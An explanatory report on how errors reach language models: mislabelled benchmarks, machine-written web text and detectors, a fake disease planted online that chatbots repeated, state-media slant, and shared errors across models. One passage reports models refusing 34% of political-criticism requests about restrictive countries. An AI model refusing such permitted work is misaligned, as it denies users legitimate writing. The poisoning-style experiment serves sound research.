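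Error rates can be higher in expert questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), by Gema and colleagues, estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an exam-style test, contained errors. Among the virology questions analysed, the figure was 57%. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written to be extremely hard. It concluded that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers. The test's makers put the figure at about 18% after their own review.

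That test's selection process probably made errors more likely. Its makers kept a question only if leading models' answers differed from the question writer's. A question with a wrong official answer passes that check easily, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

Crowd workers hired to label data may use language models to do it. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked 44 workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% had used a language model. The sample was small and chatbots do this task well, so the share may differ for other work. Even so, a dataset that a developer buys as human judgement can contain a lot of model output.

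Raters who do the work themselves may favour answers for reasons other than accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues analysed comparisons in which people had chosen the better of two answers. Agreement with the user's stated beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. In a separate test, people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a misconception to a correct one. Adding more raters does not remove an error that the raters share.

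### Weighting the labellers

When errors are independent, a developer can do better than a majority vote by giving more weight to accurate labellers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a method for doing this when nobody knows the right answers. Its example is a group of anaesthetists judging whether patients were fit for surgery.

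Suppose Ann is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and Bob and Carl are each right 60% of the time. Ann says yes, and the other two say no. The probability of these three responses is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the true answer is yes, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is no. The responses are four times as likely if the answer is yes, so if both answers were equally likely beforehand, yes now has a probability of 80%, although the majority said no.

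To estimate the labellers' accuracy, the method can start by treating the majority answer to each question as correct. It measures how often each person agrees with those answers, recalculates the answers with each person's vote weighted by that result, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. The full version also estimates how often each labeller makes each kind of mistake, since an overly cautious doctor may make different mistakes from an overly bold one.

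The method assumes that labellers make mistakes independently. If Bob and Carl both paste the questions into the same chatbot, which is right 60% of the time, they will always agree and so form the majority. In the first round they will seem 100% accurate, while Ann, who agrees with them on 58% of questions, will seem barely better than chance. The method will then ignore Ann, even though she is the best of the three labellers.

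### The scientific record

Scientific papers have passed checks that most web pages have not, but many of their findings do not hold up when other researchers repeat the work. The largest early test was *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), in which the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the repetitions.

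Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) objected that chance and differences in method could explain many of the failures. For example, one original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the repetition asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Camerer and colleagues (2018) reduced these problems by consulting the original authors and using samples about five times as large. They repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 (62%) succeeded. On average, the effects were about half as large as first reported. Both projects covered particular fields and journals, so neither rate applies to science as a whole.

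Researchers who bet on the outcomes of Camerer's project predicted them quite well, so some of what scientists know about weak findings is missing from the papers themselves. Later papers often omit it too. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) found that only 12% of citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure. The literature used to train a model may therefore contain many papers that repeat a finding for each one that casts doubt on it.

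Estimates of outright fabrication vary even more. *How Big Is Science's Fake-Paper Problem?* (2023), a report in *Nature*, said that an estimated 1.5% to 2% of papers published in 2022 closely resembled the products of paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. Sabel and colleagues (2023) gave much higher figures for 2020, including up to 34% in neuroscience. But their method relied on signs such as a private email address or a hospital affiliation, and in one test it flagged up to 44% of genuine papers. With that many false alarms, most flagged papers could have been genuine. The lower estimate is also uncertain, because software that looks for resemblance to known fakes will miss new kinds.

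### From source to model

Dodge and colleagues tested a question-answering model derived from one trained on C4 and found that it linked Jewish people with positive descriptions more often than it did Arab people. They found a matching pattern in C4, where 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mentioned Jewish people were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs that mentioned Arab people. They said they had not shown that one caused the other. The model had also been trained on other data, and to establish the cause, someone would have to change the text, retrain the model and see whether its answers changed.

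Counting the errors in a corpus is even less informative about a model's answers, because models sometimes discount false statements in their sources and sometimes produce false statements that appear in none of them.

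## How much of the web is machine-written, and how false claims circulate

Anyone auditing recent web text also has to check whether a person wrote it. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2022 that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Four research groups have since measured the share. Their headline figures range from 10% to 50%, in large part because they counted different things.

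### All pages and new pages

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took random samples of English pages from Common Crawl and checked them with Open Pangram, a program that recognises patterns of wording typical of language models. It flagged 10% of the pages collected in July 2026, but many pages in any crawl are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Among pages with a later publication date, it flagged 35%. That figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which, according to the Pew Research Center's notes on method, make up 10% to 15% of pages and are not a random selection.

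To study only new material, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages that the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of web pages, first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They ran the longest paragraph of each page through a commercial version of Pangram, which classified about 35% of the pages from the first half of 2025 as machine-written or machine-assisted. The archive may first save a page long after its publication, so some of these pages may be older than ChatGPT, in which case the true share among new pages would be higher.

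The highest figure comes from the marketing firm Graphite, whose *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026) covers English articles with a publication date and at least 100 words. Averaged over three detectors, the share of new articles that were mostly machine-written reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release. It was about 50% in early 2025 and has barely changed since. Companies publish many articles of this kind to attract visitors from search engines, so this is probably one of the most heavily automated kinds of page. Many articles also mix human and machine writing, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out. An article with a few machine-written paragraphs could still count as human in Graphite's figures.

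In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million old and new pages, in every language, from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They estimated that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained machine-written or machine-edited text. Of the four estimates, only theirs corrects for both the detector's false positives and its false negatives.

| Study | Pages counted | Date | Share | Kind of figure |
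|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% | Flagged |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% | Flagged |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | First half of 2025 | About 35% | Flagged |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | About 50% | Average of three detectors |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | 24% | Corrected estimate |

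### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written pages that it flags. Its specificity is the share of human-written pages that it correctly leaves unflagged. If both are known, they give the true share of machine-written pages:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 300 of 10,000 pages, or 3%. The true share of machine-written pages is (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. That is about 128 pages, of which the detector correctly flags 103. People wrote the other 197 of the 300 flagged pages.

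If the same detector flags 10% of the pages, the true share is 0.08/0.78, or about 10.3%. The detector misses about 205 machine-written pages and wrongly flags about 179 human ones, so the errors almost cancel out. If it flags 50%, the true share is 61.5%. An uncorrected count from this detector is therefore too high when machine-written text is rare and too low when it is common.

A detector's error rates on real web pages are hard to determine. Visokay and colleagues set the detector Open Pangram to flag 1% of the human-written English text in a test collection. At that setting, it flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages from the same period that combined English with another language. Language models had written very few of those pages, so almost all of the flags were false alarms. They tended to cluster on the same sites, perhaps because the detector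 was reacting to page templates.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a large, labelled sample of machine-written web pages. Visokay and colleagues had to rely on test collections, where Open Pangram detected 72% of fully machine-written English text but only 36% of machine-written text in other languages. Their estimate of 17% for pages with no English is therefore much less certain than their estimate of 33% for pages only in English.

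The overall estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% across the main versions of the statistical model, all of which let the detectors' error rates change once after 2021. With no change in the error rates, the estimate rose to 27.7%. In a pilot that let one of the error rates drift gradually, the estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift was allowed. The number of flags can rise because more text is machine-written or because there are more false alarms, for example because people have picked up phrases from chatbots. The published range of 22.9% to 24.4% therefore understates the uncertainty.

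A second detector could help separate these explanations, but the one they used performed close to chance on web pages, so the result depends mostly on Open Pangram. The other three groups also used Pangram detectors, although Graphite combined one with two rival products. The matching 35% figures for recent pages therefore don't independently confirm each other. In one of Visokay and colleagues' tests, a newer commercial version of Pangram missed 36% of the texts that the open version had missed, but only 4% of those the open version had caught.

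A detector's flag is even weaker evidence about a single text. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

### Why two counts of the same archive differ

Bestvater and colleagues put the machine-written share of English pages at 10%, while Visokay and colleagues put it at roughly 33%, although both used the same archive and detector. The gap is partly due to which pages they counted. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with under 500 characters of main text, which left about 58% of the archive's pages. If the excluded pages contained no machine-written text, 33% of the remaining English pages would be 19% of all English pages. A detector that caught 72% of those machine-written pages would flag about 14% of all English pages.

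Visokay and colleagues calculate a range of 13% to 19%. They say this brackets Pew's 10%, but 10% lies below the range. A stricter detector setting may explain some of the remaining difference. As Bestvater and colleagues used it, Open Pangram flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% in the other study. A setting that produces fewer false alarms usually also misses more machine-written text.

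### Where the machine-written pages are

Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which counts the links to a site and gives more weight to links from well-linked sites. They estimated that 11.6% of pages in the top group contained machine-written or machine-edited text. This group had about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, Harvard and the *Financial Times*. The estimate was 27.5% for the lowest-ranked 90% of domains, such as those of hair salons and roofing contractors. The gap barely changed when they compared groups with the same mix of languages, text lengths and domain types.

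The share was 29.5% on .com domains, but about 6% on .gov and .edu domains. Pew's uncorrected figures are lower, at roughly 10% on .com and 1% on .gov and .edu. A developer who favoured well-linked or official sites would collect less machine-written text, though well-linked sites are not always accurate. None of the four groups measured how much machine-written text remains after developers filter a crawl, so the share in a finished corpus could be higher or lower.

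The studies also seem to disagree about the trend. Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-written share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles has been flat since early 2025. Even when the share of new pages is flat, the share of all pages rises as old ones disappear. If new pages replaced a fifth of the web every year and half of them were machine-written, the machine-written share of all pages would rise from zero to 10% after one year, 18% after two and 24.4% after three.

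But these yearly gains shrink, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up. Company pages, product descriptions and other material outside Graphite's sample may have started to catch up with articles in their share of AI text, or site owners may be using AI to rewrite old pages.

### What has changed in the text

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the content of new pages changed as the machine-written share rose. The pages became more alike in meaning. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity between two pages was 0.070 for pages with machine-written text and 0.053 for the others. That is about a third higher, though the pages still had little in common on average. Pages with machine-written text also scored much higher for positive sentiment, averaging 0.70 compared with 0.34 for the others.

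These direct comparisons are better evidence than the study's correlations over time, since anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with the rise of AI. But the comparisons could partly reflect differences in subject matter, because a page selling kitchens is likely to be cheerful whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Dolezal and colleagues found no significant increase in falsehoods online as AI text spread, although most of the American adults they surveyed believed that falsehoods were becoming more common. A language model picked out up to five checkable claims per page, and 50 people recruited online looked them up. Each person checked claims from five pages, so they covered at most 250 pages, or seven or eight for each month of the study. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate increase.

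The fact-checkers also counted a claim as false only if they found reliable evidence against it. They could refute a wrong capital city, but would probably have marked an invented birthday for a minor painter as unverifiable. Kalai and Vempala argue that language models are most likely to invent things about obscure facts like this one. The result is therefore evidence that easily refuted errors are not widespread, but it is weak evidence about errors that are harder to check.

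Bestvater and colleagues found that, among pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as common between 2023 and 2026. Sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled, to about two per 10,000 words. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant loss of variety in style, but they measured style by comparing three-character sequences, which would barely detect such habits.

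### Are people writing less?

The machine-written share of the web can rise even if people write as much as before. Researchers therefore have to measure human activity directly to find out whether people are writing less.

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, has had one of the clearest declines in activity. In *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Relative to those sites, activity fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, so the decline was not limited to beginners' questions.

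When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of posting on Stack Overflow, the exchange stays private. The chatbot's company may be able to learn from it, but Common Crawl cannot collect it. This matters most for new software, which the older answers still available on Stack Overflow do not cover. Fresh human text protects against model collapse only on the subjects it covers.

The evidence from Wikipedia is less direct. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% compared with the same months of 2024. Fewer readers may eventually mean fewer editors, but page views do not measure how much people write. Some new articles are already machine-written. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff found that detectors set to flag 1% of older articles flagged over 5% of new English articles from August 2024.

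Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 that detected AI use in about 9% of them, mostly in small local papers. These papers are often the only source for local events, so if a model introduces a mistake, readers may have no other report to check it against.

### A disease that does not exist

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania to show how a claim travels from the web into chatbots' answers. The disease supposedly caused sore eyes and darkened eyelids in people who spent too long in front of screens. The team published blog posts about it, then put two papers on a preprint server, a website where researchers share work that has not been peer reviewed.

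The abstract of the second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes what looks like an ordinary trial, in which some of the fifty participants were exposed to blue light for twelve hours a day over four weeks. The rest of the material contained many signs that the study was fake. The ending "-mania" is a psychiatric term, and the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". He worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the text openly said the study was made up. The paper also thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and credited funding to the Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*.

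Chatbots still described bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted it. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, which could lead a chatbot to assume that it exists. Others were to questions that mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light, and these answers are better evidence that the chatbot had picked up the claim.

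When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested common explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania, the invented disease, only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. The accounts include example answers but do not show how often an ordinary patient would have encountered the disease.

The preprints fooled researchers too. An article in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* cited one of them and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the disease look more credible to language models. But the researchers had evidently not read the preprint carefully, so their citation added no more evidence than the followers of Goldman's guru do.

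*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, and *Nature* published a news feature about the experiment on 7 April. Three days later, the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania*, by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), almost two years after posting it.

Osmanovic Thunström explains the experiment mainly in terms of training on Common Crawl, but the dates suggest that the first answers came from live search, in which a chatbot looks up web pages before replying. Chatbots were describing bixonimania within weeks of the first blog post, whereas developers usually need months to collect text, train a model and release it. The second preprint cannot have influenced the April answers, because it appeared in May. By 2025 chatbots could have picked up the claim from either training or search. Asking the same model with search switched off would help to distinguish the two.

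The distinction affects how quickly an error can be corrected. A chatbot that searches the web can find a retraction as soon as it appears, and several chatbots began to give corrected answers after the *Nature* feature. A model that learned the claim in training may keep it until its developer retrains it.

### Propaganda and gaps in the web

No doctor had written a page saying that bixonimania did not exist, which gave it an advantage over most false claims. Researchers call a subject with little reliable material a data void. Data voids are central to a dispute about the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in many languages. The sites have few human readers but publish millions of articles a year, so some researchers suspect that they are meant to influence search engines and language models.

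NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. But NewsGuard presented each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone trying to spread it, so the 33% does not show how often chatbots repeat the claims when people ask ordinary questions. NewsGuard also sells data on misinformation to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

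Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, where 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. The references appeared mainly in answers about subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that gaps in the available information explain the references better than successful manipulation of the models.

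The two rates are not directly comparable, because the studies used different chatbots, claims and questions. The two explanations are compatible, because a network that publishes on every minor rumour will often be the only source on some of them, whether or not it planned to fill the gap. In both studies the clearest evidence concerns live search. In NewsGuard's test, for example, 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to Pravda articles. A link identifies a source the chatbot retrieved, but an answer without one could come from training or search. A separate test is needed to show whether state media in training data changes a model's answers.

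### Wikipedias with few speakers to correct them

In some languages, reliable text is scarce on almost every subject. Jacob Judah reported in *How AI and Wikipedia Have Sent Vulnerable Languages Into a Doom Spiral* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2025) that people use translation software to add articles to Wikipedia editions in languages they do not speak, often meaning to help. Volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. Kenneth Wehr, who managed the Greenlandic edition, found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of it. He asked for the edition to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed.

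Errors in small-language Wikipedias spread mainly through training. For many small languages, Wikipedia is one of the largest collections of text online, so developers use it to build translation software and language models. If the articles contain invented words or broken grammar, the next translation program can learn them, and its users can then add more faulty articles. This resembles the experiments in which each model learned from its predecessor's output, except that these languages may have very little human text to begin with.

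Judah's figures are volunteers' estimates, and nobody has yet measured the damage by training one translation system with the faulty articles and another without them. Automatic detectors are unlikely to establish how many articles are affected. Open Pangram missed almost two thirds of the machine-written text in the non-English test collection, and the languages in that collection, such as German, Russian and Chinese, are much larger. Fluent speakers could check the articles, but these editions have very few.

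## Tests of which errors finished models inherit

An error in the training text does not always reach a model's answers. A filter may remove the page that contains it, or later training may reward a different answer. Researchers therefore also question finished models on subjects where they know which mistakes people make.

### Popular misconceptions

The best-known test of this kind is TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Each question is one that some people would get wrong because of a false belief, such as the common belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. An answer counts as truthful if it contains no falsehood, so "I have no comment" passes.

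People gave truthful answers 94% of the time. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, scored 58%. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, although they did better on ordinary trivia questions in a similar format. Lin and colleagues concluded that larger models had become better at predicting human text, including its misconceptions. They had discarded draft questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly, which partly explains that model's low score. But the trend also appeared in families they had not used to select questions.

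OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA after pretraining, but much better after training on human feedback. It is likely that the model had already read both the myths and their refutations, and that the feedback taught it to give the refutations rather than teaching it hundreds of separate facts.

Many developers used a multiple-choice version of the test, which was easy to game. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a short series of yes-or-no rules could score 79.6% without seeing the questions. The true answers are worded differently from the false ones, with a quarter of them opening with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. The test's makers responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar length and form. In January 2025 they judged that the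 strongest model they had tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance on it.

A high score today is weak evidence because the questions and answers have been online since 2021 and models may have trained on them. The test also includes only misconceptions that someone had already refuted in a source its makers trusted, and rewording the questions cannot change that. A model that passes has learned to agree with the fact-checkers, whose pages are also in the corpus, but the test does not measure whether it repeats mistakes that the fact-checkers share.

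### State media, from script to answer

Most of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA are uncoordinated, but governments coordinate some of what their citizens read. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) traces how this coordination affects language models through six linked studies, five of them about China.

They began with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government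 or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would keep most of the matching documents.

The matches outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia 41 to 1. That comparison is uneven because it counts state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for wording copied from each source, the ratio was 12 to 1.

To find out whether commercial models had seen such text, the researchers gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of each of 1,000 phrases, all 20 words long and typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

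The next study trained three copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model with very little Chinese in its original training data. One copy was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted news about similar subjects from state-controlled media, and the third on other Chinese web text. Another model then compared their answers to political questions in Chinese with the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original ones. The original model's answer to whether China is an autocracy was yes, but after 64,000 scripted articles the answer was that China is a democracy. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less.

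Outsiders cannot retrain most commercial models, so the remaining studies compared answers to the same question in different languages, on the assumption that a model draws more on Chinese text when the question is in Chinese. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated to hide their original language. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. The figure was 52.8%, close to chance, for questions about other subjects. When a language model was the judge, the figure for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party produced the same pattern.

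The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, four commercial models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little or were slightly more favourable in English. The pattern held when Chinese or Spanish replaced English as the comparison. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same team, reports that a rerun with newer models, including GPT-5.5, gave the same result. For these models, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89.

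Only the training experiment shows cause and effect, and only for small open models. It may exaggerate the effect on commercial models, because Llama was trained on the scripted news last and the most recent training text tends to affect a model more. The comparisons between languages are correlational. Chinese web pages may be more favorable to China partly because of ordinary patriotism, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways besides their media. Waight and colleagues ruled out some alternatives. For example, they asked about the United States and China in the other countries' languages and did not find the same trend. They argue that state influence on training data is the best single explanation for all six results, but grant that no single study proves it. They found no evidence that governments had set out to influence the models.

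The studies also measured how favourable an answer was, not how accurate. An English answer can be too harsh, so a difference between answers in two languages does not show which is closer to the truth.

Developers' safety training could produce some differences between countries. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board asked ten models to write political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about five freer ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none. The testers were in Australia, yet some models cited Thai or Cambodian laws against insulting the king. A model could refuse in this way without having absorbed propaganda, if it had learned that such laws exist and been rewarded for caution.

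The amount of state media in training data varies greatly by language. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that state and public broadcasters supplied only 0.19% of English pages in FineWeb in 2025. Government-controlled outlets' share of those broadcaster pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, with the final jump mostly because independent broadcasters had begun to block crawlers. These figures apply 2025 ratings to every year; with 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33% to 82%. State and public broadcasters supply far more of the pages in smaller languages, including 7.8% in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur, though a good part of that comes from independent outlets.

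A general slant may be harder to remove than a specific falsehood, because a chatbot can look up the falsehood. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that when NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, the chatbots mostly debunked them.

### How often models fail together

Models from different developers could correct one another if they made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models from one leaderboard on 14,042 exam questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same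 wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On the four-option questions, the paper's regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and that two models each one standard deviation above average do so about 74% of the time.

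Models would be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than chance, because people who write exam questions try to make the wrong options tempting. Faulty answer keys may explain some of the remaining agreement. The questions came from MMLU, where Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5% contain errors. When the official answer is wrong, models that give the right one are all marked as making the same mistake. Such questions could be a large part of the apparent errors of a model that scores 90%, which would make the best models look more alike than they are.

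Shared errors matter most when one model checks another's work. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge whether statements were true. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false statements, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false statements and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept the same 0.5% of false statements. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, that overlap is 2.5%, five times as large.

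A common remedy is to choose a checker from a different family of models. Gorbett and colleagues found that this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when they used a probe to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a different type of probe it rose slightly. Each model's own error rate mattered about as much as the correlation, so a more accurate checker from the same family can be the better choice.

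Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept the statement that 61 is less than 72 and also the opposite statement, that 61 is the greater number, both have made a mistake, whichever statement is true. But if both accept only the false statement, their agreement can't be distinguished from agreement on the truth without an answer key.

The accuracy of a vote among many models is limited by how often they are all wrong at once, since a vote can only pick an answer that some model gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this rate for 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 competition problems from a set called MATH-500, all 67 failed on 17, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a joint failure rate of only about 2%,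 because groups with the same pairwise correlations can differ in how often all their models fail together. With only 17 failures, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

The 67 models can fail on a hard problem in many different ways, so a joint failure is not necessarily a shared misconception. Some of these problems may not have been very hard. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model attempt each of the full set of 500 problems twelve times. It solved all but seven at least once, so it must have solved at least ten of Chen's 17. Bad luck or differences in marking probably caused some of the joint failures.

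### What a vote among models can fix

Liu's main experiment gives the strongest evidence that voting helps. The model Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each problem, and Liu compared three ways of choosing among them. The simplest was to take the most common answer. The second was to have Qwen score its own solutions. The third used a panel of four models from different companies, including Qwen. Each model solved the problem once without seeing the twelve solutions, and Liu took the panel's most common answer.

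| Test | Most common of Qwen's answers | Qwen scores its own answers | Panel of four models | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

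The panel did best on every test. On AIME, the panel's 20-point gain over Qwen's most common answer amounts to only six of 30 problems, but its gain on OlympiadBench was measured on 674. Liu's explanation is that one model tends to repeat its own mistakes, whereas different models make different ones. In further experiments with equally accurate models, four different models still beat 32 answers from one, so the panel's advantage did not come only from including stronger members.

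Liu also measured how often all four models gave the same wrong answer, an error that voting among them cannot correct. This rate, which Liu called the shared-error floor, was zero on AIME, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro.

An error floor of 3% can do more harm than its size suggests. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and every model gets the same 30 wrong because of a shared misconception. On the other 970, each model is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. One model gets about 776 questions right. A majority vote of five models gets about 914 right and a vote of 15 gets about 966, but adding more models can't raise the score above 970.

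The 30 misconceptions also look the most reliable, because the models always agree on them. With five models, about 318 right answers are unanimous too, so roughly 9% of unanimous answers are wrong. With 15 models, chance disagreements leave only about 34 right answers unanimous, and almost half of the unanimous answers are wrong. If a developer sent only split votes to a human expert, the expert would never see any of the 30 misconceptions.

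Liu derived a formula that predicts the floor. If all *M* models are wrong on a share *E* of the questions, and *s* is the chance that a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer, then

floor = E × sᴹ

Liu calculates *E* from the models' average accuracy and the correlation between their errors. Four models that are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.25, are all wrong on 5.4% of questions, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. If *s* is 0.8, the floor is 2.2%. On Liu's seven tests, predictions of this kind were off by 0.9 percentage points on average. But in the formula, the floor shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, because each model has a separate chance of avoiding the tempting answer. If all the models learned the same mistake from the same pages, *s* is close to 1 and adding more does not help.

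There are reasons to be cautious about the high floor on MMLU-Pro. Liu attributes it to the ten answer options, which force wrong answers to coincide. But GPQA has only four options, so chance matches should be more common there, and its floor was much lower. The scores are also surprisingly low. The panel's vote reached 46% in Liu's tests, though the panel included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 85% on a sample of MMLU-Pro in Chen's. Something in the set-up probably held the models back, and it may have caused some of the errors that voting removed or failed to remove.

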